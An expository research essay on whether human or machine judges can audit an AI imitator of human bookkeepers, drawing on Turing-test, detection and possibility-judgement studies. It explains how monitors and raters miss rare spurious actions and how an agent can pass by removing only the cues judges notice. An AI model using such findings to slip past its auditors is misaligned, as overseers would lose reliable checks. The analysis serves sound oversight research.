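When a judge does no better than guessing, the imitator may be doing the same things as people in the same proportions, which leaves no difference to detect. Or the imitator may differ from people in ways the judge misses. Only the first case would reassure an auditor, but accuracy is about 50% in both, so an auditor can't distinguish them from accuracy alone.

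A Turing test held in Finland in May 2026 shows how an average near chance can mislead. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question another person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The researchers expected the model to fail because little of its training text was in Finnish. At the end, 17 participants correctly identified the person, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Participants also explained each of the 178 judgements they made during the test. When they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. Right answers led by 14 points when participants relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories or tastes, and by 29 points when they used knowledge of how language models behave, though the 29-point lead was just short of statistical significance. The chance-level average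 therefore came partly from good and bad cues cancelling out. The figures for each cue are rough, because the researchers sorted the explanations by hand and at first disagreed about 39% of them.

### Measuring the text and the judge separately

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to tell the two explanations apart. They used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about a topic such as deception or irony and explain what a character thinks or does. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that judges couldn't spot the machine by its mistakes. They paired human answers with machine answers to the same story, 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5.

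Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Some had to pick the human answer and others the machine answer, and the order of the answers varied. The model that wrote the machine answers also judged the pairs, as many times as people did.

| Judge | Author of the machine answers | d′ when picking the machine | d′ when picking the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
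| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

For people, these values correspond to accuracies of roughly 75% and 71% against GPT-4, and 65% and 55% against GPT-5. GPT-5 was right about 85% of the time. These conversions are approximate, and the true accuracies are probably a little higher, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair from only four judgements per order and their correction for perfect scores would limit it to about 2.6. They also treated the order of the answers as the signal, so for the same accuracy their d′ is about 1.4 times as large as the d′ given earlier for Wang and colleagues' pairs.

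To find out whether people had missed something, Zhao and colleagues measured the *encoding*, the information about the source contained in the text itself. They scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. They then used a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the differences between paired answers which one a person had written. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 wrote more like people than GPT-4 did, but most of the evidence was still there. The classifier had an advantage over the human judges because it was trained on labelled examples.

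*Readout* is the judge's use of that information. Zhao and colleagues fitted another model to predict the judges' choices from the same features, and compared its weights with those of the encoding model. An alignment of 1 means that a judge weights the features in the right directions and proportions, and −1 means the exact reverse. Human judges' alignment was 0.78 and 0.70 in the two tasks with GPT-4, and 0.62 and 0.35 with GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, while GPT-5's were about the same length but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many human judges still treated length as a sign of a machine. Judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week had stopped relying on length, but only when asked to pick the machine.

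GPT-5 had an alignment of 0.92 in both tasks when it judged its own generation's text. GPT-4 did much worse. When it had to pick the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually the machine's, so its d′ was well below zero.

This is good evidence that near-chance accuracy can come from poor judging. It is weaker evidence about how much would distinguish a purpose-built imitator from a person, because nobody had told GPT-4 or GPT-5 to write like a person. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write replies to social media posts in the style of particular users. Even after the researchers tried several ways of making the replies more realistic, a trained classifier told them from real ones with 70–80% accuracy. Base models, which have had no training beyond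 imitation, were harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions. Yet some of the models that were hardest to detect differed most from people in their topics and emotional tone, so a classifier, like a person, may fail because it used the wrong features.

### Machine judges and the reasons they give

An auditor might prefer a machine judge if GPT-5 judges the evidence more accurately than people do. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested machine judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing tests. The original interrogators had judged 54.6% of these pairs correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, scored 89.4%. The transcripts evidently contained clues that the interrogators had missed, even though they had chosen the questions.

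However, the language models, like people, were less accurate when the machine in the transcript had played a persona. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0%, and GPT-5.5's from 93.4% to 57.6%. The machine judges were also newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar output in training. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogues, nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. The best model reached 63%.

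A machine judge can also explain its verdicts, which would be useful if the explanations were reliable. Zhao and colleagues call a judge's knowledge of its own readout *meta-readout*, and measured it by comparing the reasons judges gave with the features that predicted their choices. GPT-5's alignment was only about 0.30. It usually named features that it did use, but it got the direction of some of them wrong. For example, it said detail and readability were signs of a machine, but treated them as signs of a person when it chose. People's reasons matched their choices better, with alignments of 0.64 and 0.62 in the GPT-4 experiments. But each person made only one judgement, so these figures describe the group and provide little evidence of how well any one rater could explain a decision.

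Other research suggests that such explanations are informative but unreliable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict its decision in a similar case. Across 18 models, explanations reduced prediction errors by 11–37%, but 5–15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

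Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that there is not yet enough evidence that language models monitor their own internal states. In one of their tests, models often reported that their internal activity had been tampered with when the researchers had changed only the prompt. They also describe a more favourable result by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a problem and found that the models could then report those weights accurately.

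Irrelevant labels can change both a verdict and its explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave language models the same pairs of summaries with true labels, false labels, meaningless badges or no labels. The models' rankings and reasons shifted with the labels. The effect was much smaller when a model had to record its evidence before stating a preference.

An auditor could therefore use a machine judge's verdicts but treat its reasons as hypotheses to test. If the judge's stated reason for flagging the bookkeeping proposal is the year 2126, the auditor can change the date to next month and see whether the flag disappears.

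### The best possible judge

Any real judge, human or machine, may miss something. It is therefore useful to know how well a judge could do who missed nothing, and Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, work this out. Suppose that half of the items come from people and half from the imitator, and that the judge knows the exact probabilities p and q of every action. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person produced action a is

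p(a) / [p(a) + q(a)].

The ideal judge answers "person" when p(a) is greater than q(a) and "machine" otherwise. This answer is right with probability max(p(a), q(a)) / [p(a) + q(a)]. The action itself comes up with probability [p(a) + q(a)]/2, so multiplying the two and summing over all actions gives

best accuracy = ½ Σ max(p(a), q(a)).

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Since p and q each sum to 1, the formula becomes

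best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

If the bookkeeping imitator is perfect except for its spurious mass of 1 in 10,000, the total variation distance is 0.0001 and the best possible accuracy is 50.005%.

Suppose a judge sees 20,000 actions, half from bookkeepers and half from the imitator. On average, one of the imitator's 10,000 actions is spurious. It changes the due date to 2126, which no bookkeeper would do, so the judge is certain that a machine proposed it. Every other action is very slightly more probable for a bookkeeper than for the imitator, so the judge answers "person" each time. This answer is right for all 10,000 of the bookkeepers' actions and wrong for the imitator's other 9,999. The judge therefore detects the only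 spurious action but gets just 10,001 of 20,000 answers right, or 50.005%.

No realistic experiment could distinguish a score of 50.005% from guessing. The auditor would need about 400 million judgements for a difference of 0.005 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Even then, the average score would not show what kind of difference the judge had found. Another imitator might ask for the timesheets in 30.01% of cases instead of 30%, pass the matter to a manager slightly less often to compensate, and never do anything spurious. Its TV would also be 0.0001, so an ideal judge would get the same score.

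If people never take the spurious actions, ε cannot be larger than TV, so under the formula an ideal judge's accuracy would set an upper limit on ε. If an ideal judge scored 52%, ε could be at most 4%. A real judge's accuracy sets no such limit, because a better judge might find a larger difference. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a score based on incomplete information may reveal that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good".

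For example, they had a model write news headlines at a low temperature, which makes it favour its most probable words. A classifier that used only human ratings of how typical each headline seemed could tell the model's headlines from journalists' with about 54% accuracy. When they added the model's own probability for each headline, accuracy rose to 87%. Each headline looked fine on its own, but a rater who sees single headlines cannot notice that the model almost never produces some of the phrasings journalists use, such as "front office" for a football team's management.

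### High accuracy without any check on spurious actions

The headline example also shows that accuracy can be high even when the model does nothing spurious. The model's fault was leaving out things people do, which total variation counts in the same way as adding things they don't. Similarly, every answer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was a correct reading of the story, so their classifier's 92.5% accuracy came from features such as punctuation and typos.

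In the bookkeeping example, the imitator might never make a typing error in its notes, and judges might use this to recognise 90% of its proposals. Suppose two such judges differ only in that one catches every spurious proposal and the other misses them all. With equal numbers of human and machine items, their average accuracies would differ by 0.005 percentage points, so an auditor who chose between them on accuracy would in effect be choosing at random.

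The auditor might even choose the wrong judge by relying on overall accuracy. GPTZero had the highest overall accuracy on Hager and colleagues' transcripts, but it identified the rule-based chatbot ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more of a language-model detector than a general AI detector, since it detects statistical patterns typical of popular language models. ELIZA's replies are plainly mechanical but don't have those patterns. Such a detector could likewise miss a spurious action that resembles neither the imitator's usual output nor anything a person would do.

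### What an item-by-item analysis can still find

The ideal judge in the bookkeeping example was certain about one item and almost completely unsure about the rest. Averaging the answers discarded that information, but an auditor who kept each answer could still use it.

Judges can detect smaller differences if they judge a whole batch from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that any difference between two sources becomes detectable with enough samples. In its general formula, the required number grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the sources. This suggests roughly 100 million samples for a TV of 0.0001, which is about right for tiny differences spread over common actions, such as asking for timesheets slightly too often. Actions that people never take are far easier to detect,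 because a single one is enough to identify the batch's source. If such actions occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 proposals has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 30,000 has a 95% chance. An ideal judge would correctly identify the source of batches of these sizes 82% and 97.5% of the time, respectively.

Real judges are rarely certain, and a spurious action may seem only somewhat odder to them than an ordinary one. A statistical method called higher criticism can help detect whether a set of proposals includes such actions. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5 (Donoho and Jin, 2014, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*).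 In an audit, each proposal would get a P-value, the share of ordinary human actions that seem at least as odd to the judge. If no proposals are spurious, about 1% will have a P-value below 1%, for example, and about 0.1% will have one below 0.1%. Higher criticism compares the actual numbers with the expected ones at many thresholds and finds the largest excess.

Donoho and Jin simulated sets of a million items in which 1 in 1,000 stood out by two standard deviations, and the method clearly distinguished these sets from sets with no unusual items. Unusual items are harder to detect at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) quote a formula for very large samples in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*. By that formula, the unusual items in a set of a million would have to stand out by at least 2.1 standard deviations to be detected at this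 rate, slightly more than the judge's d′ of 2.0 in the earlier illustration.

Kashtan and Kipnis applied higher criticism to machine-written articles into which they had inserted a few human sentences. They used a language model to measure how surprising each sentence was, converted these scores to P-values and combined them. This worked better than a classifier applied to the whole article, and it had some success with articles of only 50 sentences. But at least 10% of the sentences in those articles were human, about a thousand times the spurious share in the bookkeeping example.

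Their method also needs many reference items. With about 100 known machine sentences of a given length for comparison, they could not obtain a P-value much below 1 in 100, however strange a sentence was. Similarly, an auditor with ratings for only 100 real bookkeeping decisions could not show that a proposal was odder than all but 1 in 10,000 of bookkeepers' decisions.

A low P-value also does not make a proposal spurious. A bookkeeper who telephones the supplier's site manager to count the hours may be doing something rare but sensible, and a judge may find it as odd as the 2126 due date. Someone still has to decide which odd proposals a person might really make.

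## What the question "would a person plausibly do this?" measures

The natural way to audit a set of odd proposals is to ask people which ones a person would plausibly carry out. The audit's second premise is that their answers follow p, the true probability of each action. But "plausibly" is vague, so a rater can give a sensible answer that carries no information about p.

### Five properties of an action

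At least five different properties could lie behind a rater's yes or no.

- An action is *possible* if the circumstances allow it. For a bookkeeper, this mostly means that the accounting software accepts it.
- It is *plausible* if someone can give an intelligible reason for doing it.
- It is *typical* if it resembles what people usually do in such a situation.
- It is *probable* to the degree that people in that situation actually do it. This is p.
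- It is *acceptable* if it does no harm and breaks no rule.

All five coincide when a bookkeeper asks for the timesheets, but any two of them can differ in other cases. The table shows this for the disputed invoice, with invented values of p.

| What the bookkeeper does | Possible | Plausible | Typical | Probable (p) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the timesheets | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% | Yes |
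| Pays for all 40 hours without checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5% | No |
| Types the invoice number into the amount box | Yes | No | No | 1 in 5,000 | No |
| Proposes that an independent arbitrator rule on the ten hours | Yes | Yes | No | About 0 | Yes |
| Asks for the timesheets in one particular 60-word message | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 0 | Yes |
| Renames the supplier "Tuesday" | Yes | No | No | About 0 | No |
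| Changes the due date to 2126 | Yes | Yes | No | About 0 | No |

Busy people do pay for all 40 hours, even though it costs the firm money. Tired people make slips like entering an invoice number as an amount, though nobody has a reason to do it. The idea of calling in an arbitrator is easy to understand, but nobody would bother over ten hours' work. All seven actions in the table are possible, so a rater who judged only whether an action was possible would approve every one.

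The 60-word message raises a different problem, because any exact wording of that length is so rare that it would count as spurious if the auditor defined actions word for word. The auditor therefore has to define actions by what they do (for example, "ask for the timesheets"), and the raters have to judge the request and ignore its phrasing.

The table counts the 2126 due date as plausible because there is a reason to enter it, which is that it gets the invoice off the overdue list. A rater who pictures a lazy bookkeeper with a target to meet may well say that a person would do it. Other spurious actions that survive selection are likely to have a reason behind them too. An optimiser picks proposals that score well, and if the score measures something people also want, people would have a reason to do the same thing. Raters who take "plausible" to mean "there is a reason for it" will then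 tend to approve the proposals the optimiser picks.

### A judgement with no answer key

Researchers can easily score source judgements because they know who wrote each text, but they can't score plausibility judgements this way. If a rater says that no bookkeeper would enter the year 2126, one real case would prove the rater wrong, but records without such a case can't prove the rater right, however many there are. Even if the date never appears in a firm's records of 10,000 similar disputes, an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each dispute would be absent from that many records 37% of the time.

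An auditor can therefore measure a rater's false alarm rate but not the hit rate. The auditor can find the false alarm rate by mixing recorded human actions in with the proposals and checking how many of them the rater flags. Finding the hit rate, and so d′, requires actions that are known to be spurious. The auditor could invent absurd actions, but a rater who flags them shows only that they agree with the auditor about what is implausible.

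Agreement among raters is a poor substitute, because raters can share a mistaken rule, as the readers of dating profiles did.

### Ratings that follow real frequencies

One way around the problem is to test raters on behaviour common enough for its frequency to be counted. Hashimoto and colleagues did this in 2019 because their formula for the ideal judge requires both p and q. They could get q directly from the model, but they had to estimate p and proposed doing so by asking people.

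They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how typical sentences were. The average rating from 20 workers had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency in a large collection of Reddit comments. Each tenfold drop in frequency therefore lowered the average rating by roughly the same amount, and frequency accounted for about 85% of the variation in the ratings. If the sentences' frequencies had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an estimate of frequency based on the rating would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5.

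This is the best evidence for the second premise, and it did not require skilled raters. The researchers checked little beyond the workers' location and past approval rates, and judged that up to 20% of the ratings were low quality. Averaging removed most of that noise because the noise did not depend on which sentence a worker was rating. At the rates they paid, 20 ratings of one sentence cost 80 cents.

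The conditions were favourable, though. Hashimoto and colleagues chose Reddit because the workers knew it and because its sentences are short enough to recur at a wide range of frequencies. They also counted how often a sentence appeared in the whole collection, whereas an auditor needs to know how often people take an action in a particular situation. These frequencies can differ a great deal. For example, paying for 30 hours is ordinary, but not when the firm ordered 50.

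More seriously, the comparison leaves out sentences that nobody writes, because a frequency of zero has no logarithm and cannot be plotted. Very rare sentences also tend to be missing. The dialogue experiment used 37.3 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, and a reply with a true frequency of 1 in 100 million would be absent from a collection that size about 69% of the time. The correlation of 0.92 therefore describes how raters judge things that people are known to say, and does not show whether they can recognize things that people never do, as the audit requires.

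The rating form also mixed frequency with correctness. Workers rating news headlines were told to consider whether the headline was grammatical, on topic and factually correct. The lowest option was "Invalid", for headlines with clear errors, and the next was "Rare", for correct headlines that would surprise the reader. On this kind of form, the bookkeeper's action of typing the invoice number into the amount box would get the lowest rating, although people do make that mistake.

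### What the ratings missed

Hashimoto and colleagues then used the ratings to test several text generators. For each task, they took 100 human sentences and 100 machine sentences, and recorded each sentence's average rating and the model's probability for it, adjusted for length. A simple classifier predicted the source of each sentence from the 16 sentences most similar to it on those two measures. Their score, HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 0 when the classifier is always right and 1 when it does no better than chance. A second score, HUSE-Q, uses only the ratings.

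| Task | HUSE-Q (ratings alone) | HUSE (ratings and model probability) | Classifier's accuracy, without and with the model probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 71%, 74% |
| News headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 54%, 87% |
| Reddit replies, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 72%, 72% |
| Reddit replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 54%, 76% |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 93%, 97% |
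| Story endings copied from the training data | 0.47 | 0.00 | 77%, 100% |
| Single news sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 56%, 57% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made the model's headlines and replies almost indistinguishable from human ones by ratings alone. The ratings missed failures of diversity, not spurious outputs. The model would hardly ever write some of the things that people write.

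The rows at temperature 1.0 are more encouraging for an audit because they come from the model's unaltered distribution, from which an auditor would also draw proposals. There the ratings alone captured nearly all of the difference that the classifier could find, and the researchers conclude that human evaluation suits systems whose output is sampled directly. Raters noticed text that no journalist would write. They gave a garbled headline about vaccines being "effective against go-it-alone" an average of 2.6, compared with 4.3 for the human headline for the same story. But 2.6 is well above the bottom of the scale, so even here raters did not, on average, judge that nobody would write the headline. And if 1 output in 10,000 is spurious, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of containing one, so good scores in these rows provide almost no information about ε.

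The model's probability is also less useful for finding spurious actions than for finding gaps in diversity. The bookkeeping imitator might give a probability of 1 in 10,000 both to telephoning the site manager, which a few conscientious people do, and to the 2126 due date. If raters find both equally odd, the two actions have the same probability and the same rating, and no classifier that uses only those two numbers can separate them. To tell them apart, the auditor would need ratings that are accurate for very small values of p.

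### What happens at the bottom of a rating scale

Suppose raters know p exactly and report it on a five-point scale. A 5 means that at least 1 bookkeeper in 10 would take the action, and each lower point covers the next factor of ten, so a 2 covers actions between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Everything at 1 in 10,000 or below gets a 1. Actions with a p of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million therefore get the same rating, although the first is 10,000 times as common.

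The difference matters if the imitator gives both actions a q of 1 in 10,000, which is accurate for the more common action but 10,000 times too high for the rarer one. A quantilizer with f = 1 in 1,000 could then take either action in 10% of its decisions. If it drew on real bookkeepers instead, it could still take the more common action 10% of the time, but it would take the rarer one at most once in 100,000 decisions. The auditor cannot tell from a rating of 1 whether the imitator has copied an action's probability accurately or overestimated it.

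An auditor could make each step worth a factor of 100, so that a five-point scale ran from certainty down to 1 in 100 million. This would work only if raters had some sense of the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, and people do not seem to use rating scales that way. In an experiment in *Shades of Zero* (2025), participants rated the likelihood of described events on a slider from 0 to 100. The average rating was 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones, and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, which lie beyond the impossible.

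If these answers were percentages, improbable events would happen almost half the time and impossible ones 1 time in 20, so participants evidently used the slider to express something other than probability. Raters might well place changing a due date to 2126 near the middle of such a slider, because it is possible, along with unusual things that people really do.

The participants also knew more than their slider ratings showed. Their ratings of impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, but in an earlier experiment in the same paper, people reliably told the two apart when sorting events into categories. Part of the compression therefore comes from the form of the question, and other questions might bring out finer distinctions. But an auditor would need people to distinguish possible actions that are rare from possible actions that nobody takes.

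Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, measured how differently people rate unlikely and impossible events. They asked online workers to rate the plausibility of short sentences on a seven-point scale. They told the workers that "plausible" meant likely to occur in the real world, a definition that treats two of the five properties as one. Each sentence received about 23 ratings. Some sentence pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. Others contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny.

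The average ratings put the two sentences in the expected order in all of the possible–impossible pairs and 95% of the likely–unlikely pairs. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.78 for the impossible events and 0.38 for the unlikely ones. The study's design makes these figures look better than an audit's would. The researchers excluded workers whose ratings did not separate the possible from the impossible sentences by at least one point, which helps explain the perfect score. They also decided which sentence in each pair was the plausible one, so the 95% shows that workers agreed with them, not that the events they labelled likely happen more often.

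The language models in the study, released between 2018 and 2023, had the same difficulty to a greater degree. They favored the possible event in 93–98% of pairs but the likely event in only 74–84%. According to *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a later study of models' internal activity, language models separate such categories more reliably than earlier tests suggested, and their internal representations can predict how people sort events. A machine rater built on this finding could be a cheap substitute for human raters. But insofar as it reproduced their categories, it would also reproduce their mistakes about p.

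### How people decide what others could do

Psychologists have studied the related mistake of treating unusual events as impossible. In 2007, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged 4 to 8 whether various things could happen in real life. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, reports that the children accepted ordinary events, such as eating an apple, and rejected impossible ones, such as walking through a brick wall. But the younger children also mostly rejected events that were merely strange, such as having a pet zebra or drinking onion juice. Many later studies have found the same, including some in China and Iran.

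Adults given time to think say that such events can happen about as often as they say so of ordinary events, but they take longer to decide. As auditors, children would therefore raise false alarms about every unusual human action, while adults who judged only what could happen would let through almost anything the accounting software permits.

Small children may know more than their answers suggest. *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of what 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after seeing closely matched events. Children also accept that someone could draw the only red marble from a bag with ten blue ones. Goulding and colleagues infer that the events children reject must be unusual in some way besides being improbable.

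Precedent seems to be part of the explanation. Children are more willing to believe in a pet zebra after hearing about a pet elephant, and in someone drinking onion juice if that person is a chef. If adult raters reason similarly, their verdicts will depend on which comparable cases they can think of. A rater who had once seen a clerk enter the year 2062 by mistake might accept 2126 as another slip, while a rater who hadn't might reject it, and neither would know how often such slips happen. This is only an extrapolation from children, and raters who know the trade will have more cases to draw on.

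### When wrong seems impossible

People's views about what others *should* do also affect their judgements of what others *could* do. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports that adults often treat immoral and irrational actions as impossible by default. In one of the experiments, which Phillips describes in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants read about people with a problem, such as a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged 144 responses. Some responses were ordinary (taking a taxi), and others were physically impossible (levitating), immoral (hijacking a car) or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride).

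Almost 40% of the time, participants who had to answer within 1.5 seconds said that immoral and irrational actions were impossible, while participants with unlimited time rarely did. Watkins and Brandt replicated the effect of morality in *The moral landscape of war* (2019), a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the study's plan before they collected data.

Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022), in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, tested 240 actions and found that time pressure made participants more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible, but less likely to say so of physically impossible ones. Neither carelessness nor a general tendency to say "no" under time pressure explains this pattern well.

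An auditor can avoid putting raters under time pressure, although raters who work through thousands of proposals may hurry anyway. Even unhurried raters may still show the effect. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) note that adults asked to deliberate in the 2022 study still called immoral actions impossible more than 25% of the time. They suggest that these adults sometimes took "could" to mean "may", as in "I could not leave the room" when duty keeps someone there. Raters could easily misread "Would a person plausibly do this?" in a similar way, by taking "a person" to mean "a reasonable person".

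Judgements of probability show a similar overlap. Before their main experiments, Acierno and colleagues had other participants rate how improbable, immoral and irrational each action was. In one scenario, a mother discovers that the cake she has baked for her son's class contains nuts, which one child can't eat. The actions included an improbable one (finding a nut-free cake in the house), an irrational one (postponing the party for a month) and an immoral one (lying that the cake was nut-free). Across all scenarios, participants rated the irrational actions as more improbable than the ones written to be improbable, and the immoral actions as almost equally improbable. They may have been right, since few parents would lie about a nut allergy. But nobody counted how often people do these things, so we can't tell from the ratings whether participants were estimating frequency or expressing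 disapproval.

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, suggest why the two might be hard to separate. They reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. This helps people choose what to do next efficiently, since a stranded traveller, for example, doesn't have to consider every possible crime, but it is a source of error when a rater has to estimate p.

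Raters can make this error in both directions. Some bookkeepers approve an inflated invoice in return for a bribe, and a rater who finds that unthinkable will flag an accurate copy of human behaviour. Conversely, the imitator might propose to pay for the 30 undisputed hours in 30 separate payments. No bookkeeper would go to that trouble, but a rater might approve it because it looks harmless and even tidy. The rater might not notice that each payment is below the firm's threshold for requiring a manager's approval.

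Taylor's bound needs no list of harms, but raters give up that advantage if they judge whether an action is acceptable instead of how probable it is. A bias against harmful actions would help them to catch the 2126 due date. But an auditor who wants raters to look for harm can ask about harm directly, and will then catch only the harms that raters recognise.

Asking "Has anyone ever done this?" might help, because it cannot easily be taken as a question about what is allowed. But it did not make young children more willing to accept strange events. Pabla and colleagues asked some children aged 4 to 7 whether a person *could* do things like have a pet peacock or cheat in a game, and asked others whether anyone ever *had*. Children asked the second question said yes to the strange events about a fifth of the time, compared with a third for those asked the first. Most of the youngest also denied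 that anyone had ever done things like cheating or tripping someone, which they had very likely seen. The researchers leave open whether adults in a hurry would make the same mistake.

Even if adults answered the new question perfectly, it would be too lenient for an audit. If the world's bookkeepers have dealt with a billion disputed invoices, an action with a p of 1 in 100 million will have happened about ten times, so the correct answer is yes.

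## Judging actions instead of text

Almost everyone in the experiments so far judged words, in an essay, a chat or a description of an event. An auditor of the bookkeeping imitator needs judgements of its actions. The audit's third premise is that people's skill at judging text carries over to judging actions.

Actions give a rater less evidence than text does. A 100-word passage contains a hundred word choices, so a reader who misses one clue may notice another, but changing a due date takes only a few keystrokes. A long series of actions can have something like a style, most obviously in its timing, though researchers may remove the timing. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a chess test in which judges watch every game at a fixed three seconds per move, because the players' real thinking times would make the machine too easy to spot.

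Whether an action is right may also depend on context that the rater doesn't see. Paying for 30 hours looks right to a rater who doesn't know that the firm already paid the same invoice last week. And the consequences may come much later. If someone changes the due date to 2126, the firm may not notice until the supplier threatens to sue.

### Running across a game map

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed judges only recordings, with no text, of people and two artificial agents steering a character across a large 3D game map to one of 16 target locations. Both agents had learned the task by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching the target quickly. The *symbolic* agent received only numbers, such as the distance to the target, while the *hybrid* agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

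Each of 60 judges watched ten pairs of side-by-side videos and chose the one in each pair more likely to show a human player. Six of the pairs showed a person in one video and an agent in the other. On these pairs, judges who saw the hybrid agent were right 84% of the time, and those who saw the symbolic agent were right 77% of the time. These rates correspond to d′ values of about 1.4 and 1.0, so people with no special training did nearly as well on movement as Wang and colleagues' specialists did on text. However, nobody had designed these agents to move like people.

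The other four pairs compared the two agents with each other. Most judges thought the hybrid agent was more human-like, although it had been slightly easier to tell from a person. How often they chose it also depended on what else they had watched. Judges who had been comparing people with the hybrid agent chose it 78% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had been comparing people with the symbolic agent. If ratings of human-likeness depend on the other items in a batch, an auditor can't safely compare ratings from different batches.

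Devlin and colleagues also trained software classifiers to do the judges' job. The two most accurate used only the character's position over time, and identified the source of 85% of the test recordings. The routes therefore contained evidence of the source, apart from any in the camera's behavior.

### An agent that passed without copying anyone

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, tried to build an agent that would pass this test. They noticed that the two older agents swung the camera or turned abruptly, ran into walls, and sometimes moved oddly slowly. They then trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a penalty for each of these faults and let it turn by smaller angles. They did not train it on recordings of people.

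Online workers judged the agents, 50 for each of the older agents and 92 for the new one. Each judge watched six pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that showed movement more like a person's in the real world. The median judge was right about five of the six pairs (83%) with both older agents, but only three (50%) with the new one. The researchers counted an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the median included 50%, and only the new agent passed.

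The median is a coarse measure because a judge who sees six pairs can get only seven possible scores. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right about each pair, the median would still be three out of six. When Milani and colleagues repeated the calculation on random subsets of 50 judges, the interval ran on average from 44% to 63%. All the judges of an agent also saw the same six clips of it, taken from 100 recordings. If the agent had run in circles in one of those recordings, the judges would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing that clip.

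The agent passed because its developers removed the oddities that viewers could see. Smoother turning may well be closer to how people play, so the judges were not necessarily mistaken, but the test did not measure whether the agent's routes had become more like human ones. A developer who fixes whatever raters complain about will gradually remove the evidence they rely on, while leaving the differences they never noticed. In the bookkeeping example, an equivalent imitator would write tidy notes and sensible-looking entries but still occasionally change a due date to 2126.

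The judges' explanations show that they relied heavily on visible cues. Milani and colleagues classified 395 explanations, and the most common topics were how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often. However, accurate judges more often took smooth movement as a sign of a person, while inaccurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a machine to move perfectly. Judges who knew the game, or action games in general, were no more accurate than the rest.

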